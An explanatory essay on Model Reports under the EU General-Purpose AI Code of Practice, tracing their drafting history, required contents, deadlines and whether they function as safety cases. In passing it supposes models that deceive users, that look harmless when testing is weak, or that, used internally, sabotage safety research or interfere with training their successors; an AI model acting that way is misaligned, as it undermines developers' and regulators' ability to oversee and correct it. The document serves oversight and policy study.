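# Model Reports under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and whether they work as safety cases

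## What is a safety case, and what does the EU Code require?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that offer AI models in the European Union. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, the EU's executive, which published the final text on 10 July 2025. Companies follow the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. One of its three chapters, on safety and security, applies only to developers of the most capable models. For each such model, the developer sends a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. The developer must justify in the report its view that the model's large-scale risks are acceptable.

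Engineers who build military aircraft or railways have long had to produce something similar to a Model Report, called a safety case. A safety case is a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Code never calls the Model Report a safety case, and judging whether the term fits requires a clear understanding of both.

### Claim, argument and evidence

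The standard definition of a safety case comes from British defence procurement. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), better known as Defence Standard 00-56, requires contractors to produce a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe "for a given application ...". The ministry's guide for its project teams, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), still uses this definition. According to the ministry, regulators of almost all highly complex industries now use safety cases, especially where the processes are hazardous.

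Safety engineers commonly divide a case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. Evidence is whatever bears on the claim, and the ministry's guide accepts many sorts: facts, history, analysis, test results, expert judgement. The argument is the reasoning that joins the two and explains why this evidence is enough for this claim. An invented case for a passenger lift might run:

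- Claim: if the ropes break during ordinary passenger use in this ten-storey building, the car will not fall to the bottom of the shaft.
- Evidence: in 20 drop tests at 125 per cent of the rated load, the safety brake stopped the car every time.
- Argument: the brake grips the guide rails and works without the ropes, and a load sensor keeps the car from moving with more weight than the tests used, so the tests cover the worst fall that ordinary use can produce.

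Someone who doubts the claim can now question specific points, such as whether 20 drops were enough or whether the record of a new brake is any guide to one that is fifteen years old. Without the argument, they would have only a test log and would have to guess what it was meant to prove. The UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, uses the same three parts in its worked example.

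Defence Standard 00-56 focuses mainly on the argument. The contractor must demonstrate that the evidence is sufficient, with more effort required for systems that are more dangerous, complex or unfamiliar. The contractor must also record every assumption and judgement behind a risk estimate, so that another person can reconstruct the estimate and check it. According to the Ministry of Defence guide, the purpose of this documentation is to let the parties agree on whether the safety claim is valid. Where an outside regulator has to approve the system, the safety case includes both the contractor's evidence and the regulator's approval or rejection.

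A safety case is a body of material that the contractor starts at the concept stage and maintains for the rest of the contract. A safety case report summarizes that material at a particular moment for the people who have to make a decision, so it can only be as good as the underlying case. A developer also hands over the Model Report at a particular moment, so it most closely resembles a safety case report.

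### The AI Act's rules for the most capable models

The rules discussed here apply to general-purpose AI models themselves, whereas much of the AI Act regulates AI by what people use it for, such as medical devices or recruitment. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. Examples include the large language models behind chatbots.

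A smaller group of these models carries "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) of the Act defines as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model. An ordinary chatbot error, even a costly one, does not qualify.

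Capabilities are hard to measure, so Article 51 uses training compute as a proxy. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, to train it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a fragment of training text). On that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 is roughly 10^25. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the threshold or it knows that the model will. The developer can argue in the same notification that the model does not belong in the class.

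The 10^25 FLOP threshold may be becoming a less useful proxy. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter published a statement with it, which appears at the start of *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. They had drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update it or look at measures other than computing power. The EU left Article 51 unchanged when it amended the AI Act in July 2026.

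A developer whose model falls in the class has four duties under Article 55(1), on top of the documentation and copyright duties that apply to general-purpose models more widely. In the wording of the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, with the legal phrasing cut down, the developer must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and document that testing;
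- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies;
- keep the model and the hardware it runs on adequately secure against cyberattack.

Meeting these duties would produce a lot of evidence. But none of them requires the developer to argue that the model is safe enough, and Article 55(1) does not define how much remaining risk is too much. The Code adds both the word "acceptable" and the duty to justify why the remaining risk is acceptable.

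### What the Code is worth in law

Article 56 of the Act provides for codes of practice. Under Article 55(2), developers may rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance" with the four duties until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. It carries more weight than a code because a developer that meets it gains a presumption of conformity with the duties, to the extent that the standard covers them. A regulator that disagrees then has to show that the developer does not comply.

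Under Article 55(2), only compliance with harmonised standards gives a developer the legal presumption of compliance, though some commentary mistakenly extends it to the Code's signatories. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) correctly states that a company can use the Code to demonstrate compliance but gets no legal presumption from doing so. Objective A of the Code likewise describes it as a guide for demonstrating compliance and states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" that a developer has complied.

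The Commission's adequacy decision does not change this. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that on 1 August 2025 the Commission published an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. The AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed the Code separately. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) now describes the Code as an "adequate voluntary tool" that both bodies have confirmed. The finding means that a developer who does everything in the Code has addressed what those articles require, but it does not establish whether any particular developer has done so.

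The original Article 56(6), which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, let the Commission approve a code by implementing act (a binding legal measure) and give it "general validity" across the Union. The amending law of July 2026 removed that power. Under the new wording, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the obligations, monitors how well it works and publishes its view of the code's adequacy. Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved code of practice", although Article 56(6) no longer provides for approval. The Commission treats its adequacy finding as sufficient endorsement. Under *Article 56* as amended, the Commission also keeps a fallback power to set common rules of its own by implementing act.

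In practice, the gap between the Code and a true presumption is probably narrower than the legal texts suggest. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than it offers companies that prove compliance in other ways. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. It would also be awkward for the Commission to call the Code adequate and then penalise a company that had fully followed it. That would not make the penalty unlawful, though, and a signatory that files a weak Model Report cannot use its signature as a defence.

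### Who has signed, and what the others must do

Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories on 1 August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 that had signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Pleias. Fewer companies will write Model Reports than signed the Code, because the safety chapter is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk, and the drafters expected at most 15 such developers.

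xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the Safety and Security chapter alone. For transparency and copyright it has to satisfy the Commission by what the Commission calls "alternative adequate means". For Model Reports, then, xAI is in the same position as a full signatory.

The important absence is Meta, which declined to sign in 2025, as Bertuzzi reported, and was still not on the Commission's list in September 2026. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, three of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list either. Meta has accepted a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content (De Biase, 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*). That code is easily confused with this one but does not deal with systemic risk.

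A developer that does not sign the Code still has the same four duties under the AI Act. Under Article 55(2), it must demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance, which the Commission then assesses. The article does not prescribe a form for this demonstration, so a non-signatory could send the AI Office something very like a Model Report, a full safety case, or test results with no accompanying argument, and defend the choice. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The complaint is understandable, because companies that decline have no known form to follow. Still, they can decline, so the Model Report binds only companies that sign the Code.

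The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives a timetable that applies to both signatories and non-signatories. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply.

### What a signatory takes on

A company that signs the safety chapter first adopts a Safety and Security Framework, a company-wide document on how it assesses, judges and reduces systemic risk. For each model, its staff then identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, staff add safeguards and repeat the process. The company must complete this process at least once before placing the model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU, and it tells the AI Office the outcome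 in the Model Report.

The search for risks is partly open-ended. The company draws up its own inventory of what could go wrong, using research, incident records and what it knows about the model. But Appendix 1.4 of the chapter also specifies four systemic risks that every signatory has to examine:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk: the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or makes the attack much worse.
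- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated attacks on computer systems at large scale, including on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

None of the four risks resembles a falling lift. Lift engineers know how lifts can fail because many have failed, and they can drop a car down a shaft twenty times to see what happens. Nobody can test a loss of control over a frontier model in that way. Signatories acknowledge this limit in the chapter's recitals (Future of Life Institute edition), where they accept the precautionary principle for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed with the available science and agree to extrapolate from current trends when they look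 for risks. A developer therefore has to rely on indirect tests and judgement, which makes the reasoning from evidence to conclusion more important than it is for a lift.

The definition creates a second difficulty. A British defence contractor argues that a system is safe for one application in one environment, but a general-purpose model has no single application, and its developer will not know most of the environments in which it will be used. The recitals only partly address this. Under them, the chapter covers models and not the systems that others build from them, but signatories should take into account the software and computing power that users can foreseeably add. A developer could respond by arguing that the model is safe within stated limits, such as access through the developer's own servers with its filters running. It could also make a broad claim about the model and hope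 that the evidence is enough to support it.

A Model Report resembles a safety case in that the developer must give a public authority its reasons for thinking that a dangerous technology is safe enough to release. Whether it serves the same purpose depends on whether the developer must also show why its evidence is sufficient, and whether anyone outside the company could dispute that.

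## How did the drafters settle on a Model Report?

The drafters called the document a report from the first version onward, but they changed its contents. Between November 2024 and July 2025 they added a duty to justify why a model's risks are acceptable, and they dropped or softened several rules that would have helped outsiders check the justification. In their notes on the drafts, they explained many of these changes, mostly by citing objections from AI developers, but did not explain why they chose a report over a safety case.

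### Three drafts and a final text

The AI Office chose the drafters for their expertise and independence, including freedom from financial interests. Three of their four working groups wrote the rules on systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the one on technical safeguards and Marietje Schaake the one on governance.

The drafters worked fast. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) came out on 14 November 2024, and comments closed two weeks later. The team had three weeks to read 354 responses before it issued the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 19 December. That version drew 336 responses. The European Commission published the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) on 11 March as four documents, one for the short commitments and three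 for the detailed measures. The final safety rules, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), appeared on 10 July, ten weeks after the deadline in the AI Act.

The phrase "safety case" does not appear in the systemic-risk rules of the first two drafts or in the final chapter. It is also absent from the third draft's list of commitments and its detailed measures on the Framework, risk assessment, safeguards and the Model Report. So there is no sign in these texts that the drafters started with safety cases and later dropped the term.

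The name changed once, in December, when the chairs added "Model" to the first draft's "Safety and Security Report". They wanted to stress that each report concerns a single model, while keeping a clear link to the Framework.

### How the duty to justify came in

Under the first draft, the report was mainly a record of results. A developer would set out its risk assessment before and after adding safeguards, its tests of those safeguards, and any cost-benefit analysis behind a release. The report would "form the basis" of decisions to develop or deploy the model, but no provision required the developer to explain how the results led to those decisions.

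In December, the drafters added a requirement for "a clear chain of reasoning" from the evidence in the report to the "safety and security claim(s)" behind a release (Measure 5.3 of the second draft). Claims, reasoning and evidence are the three parts of a safety case, and no other version of the Code comes as close to safety engineers' vocabulary.

The developer also had to state the conditions under which its conclusions would no longer hold. Suppose a developer concluded that a model was safe to release because a filter blocked questions about weapons. It would have to state that the conclusion fails if users find a reliable way past the filter. The AI Office would then know to reopen the question if it learned that users had found one.

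The resemblance to a safety case may be accidental. In their note on the change, the chairs did not mention safety engineering. They presented the duty to give reasons, in Measure 5.3, as a replacement for a rule they had just removed, which would have given the AI Office the same report that the company used internally to make its decisions.

In March, Measure II.8.2 of the third draft required "sufficient justification" that the model's systemic risk was acceptable, with a safety margin and an explanation of that margin. The second draft had asked the developer to justify its decision and encouraged it to consider the benefits of releasing the model. Some respondents had pointed out that many factors can shape a decision to release, so the chairs narrowed the required reasoning to whether the safeguards were adequate. The measure also no longer encouraged developers to consider benefits.

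The written justification also mattered more because the drafters had abandoned numerical targets. The second draft had suggested, for example, reproducing half of the evaluations used as evidence for the highest risk tier. The chairs deleted such targets because companies could game them, and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. A company could indeed have reached 50 per cent by reproducing its easiest tests. But a regulator can check a percentage more easily than whether a justification is "sufficient".

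Two other changes in March affected how strong the justification had to be:

- The second draft had asked developers, where possible, to define risk tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale" across companies. The chairs removed this because it contradicted the freedom they had given developers to define tiers in different ways. Each developer would now argue that its model met a standard of its own.
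- Only larger companies had to explain why each evaluation was valid and reproducible. Small and medium-sized developers still owed a justification, but with less explanation of the evidence under it.

The third draft also linked updates to the argument that the risk was acceptable. The first draft would have required developers to update each report at least every six months. Some readers thought the second draft contained the same rule, and developers strongly preferred reviews prompted by events. In response, the chairs required an update when a material change undermined the argument. Serious incidents, new capabilities and better testing methods could all count. This is closer to how engineers maintain a safety case than a fixed schedule is, because developers have to ask whether their reasons still hold, though it also relies on them to notice when those reasons no longer do.

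In the final text, the developer must give a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, describe its safety margins and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The words "chain of reasoning" no longer appear. Unlike the second and third drafts, the final chapter has no notes on changes, so it is unclear whether the drafters meant to ask for less or only to shorten the sentence.

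### What became of five rules in the first draft

While the duty to justify grew, the drafters weakened most of the rules that would have exposed the justification to outside scrutiny.

| First draft | Second and third drafts | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Developers send reports to the AI Office ahead of the decisions they concern (20.3) | Due by the time of release, with submission two weeks earlier encouraged (second draft) | Due before release, as a rule |
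| The AI Office gets the same report that the company uses internally (13.8) | Removed in the second draft | Absent |
| The report includes a review of its own results, external for more severe risks (13.7) | No separate review; developers include outside assessors' reports where they exist | Outside evaluations form part of the report |
| The company states when outside bodies have input or must authorise a decision (14.3) | The company states whether outsiders have input; no authorisation needed | The company describes any outside input |
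| Developers publish Frameworks and reports, with redactions (22) | Model cards or system cards suffice (second draft); publication only where necessary (third draft) | Summaries, only where necessary |

Developers worried that submitting a report before release might imply that they needed approval to release the model. In the second draft, the chairs therefore made the report due at release and stated in their note that it was not due earlier. Officials would then first read the report when people were already using the model. The final rule is somewhat stricter, and the Future of Life Institute summarises it as submission before release.

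The first draft would have required developers to write a report on every model with systemic risk that they developed, and to update it at milestones during training. From the second draft onwards, they had to create reports only for models that reach the market. A developer could therefore make its most important decisions about training a model, or about using it internally, before it owed the AI Office a Model Report.

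Measure 13.8, which was one sentence long, would have had companies use the same report internally and externally, so that regulators would know whether the report they received was the one managers actually read. Some respondents called the rule onerous and argued that it would harm internal decision-making. The chairs gave the example of a legal department that makes staff get strict approval before they research systemic risks.

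The complaint about burden is weak, since sending an existing report takes less work than writing a second one. The worry about lawyers is more serious. If every frank internal assessment goes to a regulator, a company may write fewer of them, and the managers and the regulator would then both be reading a worse report.

The replacement does not solve the original problem. Measure 5.3 covered the reasoning "used to justify" a release, which could mean either the reasoning that persuaded the executives or an account written afterwards for the AI Office. A company could approve a model based on a memo full of doubts, then send the AI Office a version that played them down. The final text partly addresses this by also requiring the developer to describe how it reached the decision to proceed.

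The first draft would have required every report to include a second opinion on the results, the methods and any cost-benefit analysis. For more severe risks, the reviewer would have come from outside the company. The drafters dropped the rule in December, and the chairs' note on the Model Report does not explain why.

The second draft required developers to check, six months after release, whether their Model Reports had provided enough evidence to assess compliance with the Framework. The chairs cut this check in March after complaints, particularly from developers, that it added paperwork without a matching gain in safety. The drafters kept a role for outside assessors before release, at first only where a model might add new risk or the company lacked expertise. The second draft also required developers to say in the report if they disagreed with an assessor's conclusions.

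But testing a model is different from reviewing a report. An assessor might thoroughly test whether a model can help someone build a weapon without seeing the paragraph in which the company concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable. The second draft only encouraged developers to have outsiders assess their Model Reports as a whole.

The drafts also changed who the technical detail was for and what it had to let them do. The first draft required enough scientific detail for "independent assessment" of the methods. The second required enough for the AI Office to assess them, and the third required enough for the AI Office to understand how the company had carried out its risk assessment and safeguards. The chairs did not comment on these changes, which may have been ordinary redrafting, but a reader can understand what a company did without having enough information to judge whether it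 did it well.

Under the first draft, each company had to say in its Framework when a decision would have outside input or "require authorisation" from bodies such as the AI Office. A company could have answered "never". In December the chairs removed the reference to authorisation from this duty and added that developers needed neither outside involvement nor permission. Developers only had to be open about whether outsiders had a say. The chairs aligned this with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. This was a smaller retreat than it looks, because the first draft had not required companies to get outside approval.

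Under the first draft, developers would have published their reports, leaving out material that would increase systemic risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree. Developers objected that this was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. In the second draft, the chairs let them publish model cards or system cards instead, the documents many companies already release to describe a new model and its tests. Under the third draft, developers had to publish information only "where necessary" to assess and reduce systemic risk. The final text keeps that condition and has developers publish summaries.

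This change matters when comparing Model Reports with safety cases because it limits who can find mistakes. A researcher who knows of a flaw in an evaluation cannot point it out if the company's summary omits the evaluation. The AI Office may notice the flaw itself, but it gets less help from outside researchers.

### Who asked for what

The public record of these arguments is one-sided because the clearest account of the responses comes from the chairs' own notes, which do not name the respondents. According to the second draft, developers feared that strict outside testing would become a de facto approval system at a time when few qualified assessors existed. Other groups kept pressing for mandatory outside testing before release. The chairs settled on a conditional rule and reminded developers that they did not have to follow an assessor's recommendations.

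The complaints continued after the third draft. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, welcomed the progress on transparency but called other provisions overly complex, inflexible or beyond the requirements of the Act. It argued that they would use up limited risk-management resources without clear benefit. It is fair to test any reporting rule by whether its benefits justify the resources it uses, and the six-monthly reviews may well have failed that test. The argument is less persuasive against the rule on sharing the internal report, which would have required few resources.

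The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, was more supportive. Its director, Gaia Marcus, compared the Code to safety standards for car engines, which mean regulators don't have to separately certify every car with the same engine. The comparison is a good argument for examining the model itself, however that is done.

The chairs' notes on the Model Report mention no request for a safety case. This is weak evidence that nobody made one, because the first two drafts drew 690 responses in total and the notes summarise only the objections that led to changes.

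### Why a report?

The only documented reason concerns the word "Model". Anything further about the choice of name is inference.

The drafters may have avoided the term "safety case" in later drafts because it hinted at licensing, but that does not easily explain why they left it out at the start. They chose "report" in November 2024, before they had any comments on a draft, and in the same draft they had reports going to the AI Office early and referred to outside authorisation. The chairs then spent much of the second draft assuring developers that the Code did not involve a regulator's approval. A British defence safety case can include such approval, so using the term would have made that assurance harder to give.

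A more mundane explanation fits the dates better. The drafters had started work only in October, and they probably chose "report" because it was the ordinary word for something that a company writes and sends to a regulator. The chairs said that the AI Act had been their main guide, and the Act does not use the term "safety case". Other EU laws call comparable documents reports. AI companies were also already publishing model cards and system cards, which the chairs soon accepted as substitutes for a published Model Report.

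## What must a Model Report contain, and when is it due?

In Commitment 7 of the safety chapter, Measures 7.1 to 7.5 list what goes into a Model Report, 7.6 covers updates and 7.7 covers delivery to the AI Office. The chapter does not prescribe a format or a length. A developer can refer to documents it has already sent to the AI Office, and it can write one report for several models if its work on one cannot be understood without the others.

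### The model and the decision to go ahead

Under Measure 7.1, the developer describes the model's architecture, training method and training data at a high level, and explains how it differs from their other models on the market. They also describe the model's capabilities (what it can do, such as finding flaws in software), propensities (what it tends to do, such as deceiving users) and affordances (features of its set-up that extend its reach, such as internet access). A model that can write malicious code is more worrying if it also tends to ignore instructions and can send the code to other computers.

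The developer then sets out how it intends the model to behave. This specification includes the principles the model should follow, which take priority, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything). Officials can compare the specification with the test results. If the developer lists nerve agents as a topic to refuse, but a test transcript shows the model explaining how to make one, either the safeguards failed or the testers used a version without them. The developer also has to describe each version and its safeguards, so officials should be able to tell which happened.

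Measure 7.2 covers the decision to proceed. The developer must justify its view that the risks are acceptable, using criteria from its own Framework, and state its safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

The developer must also describe how it made the decision, including whether outsiders had input and whether independent testers' findings informed it. The final text omits the second draft's requirement to report disagreements with assessors, but a company that overruled a tester's warning would still struggle to describe its decision honestly without mentioning the warning.

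### The evidence on risks and safeguards

Most of the report's bulk comes from Measure 7.3. On the risks themselves, the developer must provide:

- how it identified the risks, and how it thinks each could lead to harm;
- its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into products, with the uncertainties;
- an estimate of each systemic risk, and a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and with the model "fully elicited";
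- all relevant evaluation results, with an account of how testers ran and scored each evaluation and, where applicable, how the model compared with humans;
- the access and resources that internal and external testers had.

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out everything a model can do, for instance by giving it better tools or more computing time. If they don't try hard enough, a dangerous model can look harmless. By comparing results with and without safeguards, officials can see how much of the claimed safety comes from the safeguards. If the model is acceptable only behind a filter, the filter deserves most of their attention.

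The developer also sends at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that others can interpret the results for themselves. Five samples are enough to expose a crude problem, such as a software fault that made the model fail most of its tasks, but will probably miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in 1 per cent of runs, the chance that five samples include a case is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5 per cent. Officials would need about 300 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

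Two further rules partly make up for this. The developer must include any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk, whether or not the random draw picked it, though this relies on the developer to recognise and hand over its own worst cases. It must also supply a "sufficiently large number" of random samples if the AI Office asks, which relies on officials to suspect that five samples have missed something.

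The developer must describe every safety measure, why it is robust enough against deliberate attack, and its limits. As an example of a limit, Samwald and colleagues say that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to identify. The developer must also state its Security Goal, meaning the attackers it intends to keep out. These include insiders and outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. If the developer replaces one of the chapter's listed security measures, it must explain why the substitute works as well.

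Under the last part of Measure 7.3, the developer gives a high-level description of how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to do so. It also describes how future versions and more advanced models may differ in capabilities and propensities, and which new safeguards it plans. These descriptions could alert the AI Office to a more dangerous model before that model's own report arrives. But companies' plans change, and under the recitals officials will treat such information as provisional.

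### Outside reports and news about the field

Measure 7.4 requires the Model Report to include any available reports by independent external evaluators and outside security reviewers, where confidentiality allows. Evaluators still decide whether to publish their findings, and including a report does not mean the company endorses it. A company that used no external evaluator for its model tests must explain why. It can argue that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed the process, or that it searched early and found nobody qualified. If it used an evaluator, it must explain its choice.

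Under Measure 7.5, the developer reports anything about the model that materially changes the field's "systemic risk landscape" in ways that matter for managing risk. Examples include an architecture that gets much more capability from the same computing power, a training technique that makes it easier to spread training across many sites, and a model whose chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before answering) has become harder for people to read.

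A traditional safety case would have little reason to include much of this part of the report, which gives the AI Office information it could use to supervise the whole industry. For example, a more efficient architecture might allow other companies to build dangerous models more cheaply, even if it makes the developer's own model no more dangerous.

### What a developer may leave out

Small and medium-sized enterprises, and the somewhat larger firms that EU law calls small mid-caps, may reduce the level of detail in their reports "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints". They must still write a report and cover every measure. The concession depends on the size of the company, although a small developer's model could be as dangerous as a large one's. Under the recitals, the level of detail should also be proportionate to the risk, which limits the concession somewhat.

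The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security laws that bind the developer require them. Developers therefore cannot redact the report to protect commercial secrets, though they can remove such secrets from the summaries they publish. The exception also covers national security laws from outside the EU, so an American developer could rely on American law. It is most likely to matter for weapons-related tests that involve classified knowledge, where missing evidence would also be most serious.

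### A release in February 2027

Suppose a developer releases a new model in the EU on Monday 1 February 2027. It must create the Model Report before that date and give the AI Office access to it by the time of release. The Future of Life Institute's summary, "submission before release", is slightly too strict, since a company can deliver the report on the day of release. The AI Office should already have the developer's Framework by then. A new signatory must approve its Framework at least two weeks before release, here by 18 January, and share it within five business days.

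Measure 7.7 also allows a delay of up to 15 business days, which would move the deadline for the full report to Monday 22 February. This applies only if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim report "without delay". The interim report contains the justification and other material from Measure 7.2 and news about the risk landscape from Measure 7.5.

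For those three weeks, officials might have the developer's reasoning without most of the evidence for it, because the evaluation results, samples and outside reports could arrive later, while people were already using the model. Officials could look for gaps in the reasoning, but they could not check whether the tests supported it unless the developer had chosen to include the results.

Samwald and colleagues do not define good faith or state whether a company must ask for the extra time. The European Commission promised to treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith during the first year of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. That year ended on 2 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), Mätzler describes supervision before that date as very cooperative and reports that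 the AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later. A developer releasing a model in 2027 cannot rely on the Commission's promise and would need the AI Office to trust it based on its own record.

Many kinds of release count as placing a model on the market. The law firm Freshfields lists the Commission's examples, which include offering the model through a chatbot, an app, a cloud service or a programming interface, or as a download. It doesn't matter whether users pay. Only release in the EU counts, so a developer that launches in the United States in February and in the EU in May has until May to deliver its report.

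### When the developer must update the report

A developer must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The examples in Measure 7.6 include:

- a condition that the developer listed in the report as one that would defeat the justification has come about;
- the model has changed materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use;
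- people are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways;
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
- new developments cast doubt on the original tests, or testing methods have materially improved.

The last example means that a report can go out of date even if the model and its users stay the same. If researchers invent a much better way to detect deception, a developer may have to revisit a conclusion it reached with a weaker test.

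The deadline for updating a Model Report depends on what prompted the update. A developer that deliberately changes a model must complete a new risk assessment and the updated report before offering the changed version on the market. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete them after becoming aware of the problem. In both cases, it must normally send the update to the AI Office within five business days of a "confirmed update", meaning one that has passed the company's own approval process.

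So the five days begin when managers approve the updated report, not when the company learns of the problem. If researchers publish a reliable way past the model's filter on 1 March 2027, a month after the release, and managers approve the updated report on 17 March, the AI Office must have it by 24 March. If they approve it on 14 April, the deadline moves to 21 April, and the AI Office can object to the wait only on the ground that it was unreasonable. The delay matters less for the worst events, because signatories must separately send a first report on a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

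A deliberate change to a model leaves a smaller gap. A developer could approve an update to its Model Report on Friday 12 March, release the changed model that afternoon and send officials the update a week later. The developer would have finished its analysis before release, as the measure requires, but officials would see it only afterwards.

The fixed six-month schedule from the first draft survives for a developer's most capable models on the market. The developer in the example would owe an updated report by about the start of August 2027, even if nothing had undermined its justification. There are three exceptions:

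- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report or update;
- the developer will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk the developer has identified.

These exceptions remove a lot of repetitive paperwork, but a developer that relies on one must still update the report if its justification fails. The exception for an upcoming model is the loosest because it depends on a prediction. Samwald and colleagues do not state what happens if the developer misses its launch date. The safest reading is that the update becomes due once the developer can no longer expect to release the new model within a month.

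### Models that stay inside the company

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing or using a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, and the glossary defines "use" to include the signatory's own use. But a company that gives a powerful new model only to its own staff does not yet have to send the AI Office its reasons for judging the risks acceptable.

Developers can use a model internally for weeks or months before they announce or launch it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally from 24 February 2026. It announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch.

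Internal use carries its own risks. Staff may work with versions that lack the usual safety filters, and the models may have access to the company's code and training systems. A model with that access could sabotage safety research or interfere with the training of its successors, and the company might not notice until after releasing one of them.

The reporting duty covers some internal use. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose models, the AI Act's obligations apply to a model used for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect people's rights in the Union. A developer that used an unreleased model to screen job applicants in Paris would probably be covered. It is less clear whether a developer that used one to write research code would be.

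Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers models deployed internally. The argument against coverage is that the Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer places them on the market, and that the definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Pistillo finds it more persuasive that companies usually build their internal models into tools for staff, and that under recital 97 of the Act a model inside a system in service should count as placed on the market. Models developed and used solely for scientific research would still be exempt. If regulators adopted this view, many internal models would need a Model Report much earlier, because the Code uses the Act's definition of placing on the market.

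The Model Report is due at release, so the AI Office may read about a model's internal use only after the internal period has ended. Delaney and colleagues therefore overstate what the Code requires when they treat it as already requiring reports on internal use, though they concede that the EU rules are less clear-cut than those of California and New York. They cite Measure 7.1, under which the developer describes how it has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and the duty in Measure 7.3 to describe security measures, but both descriptions belong to the report due at release. In California, by contrast, large developers must report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

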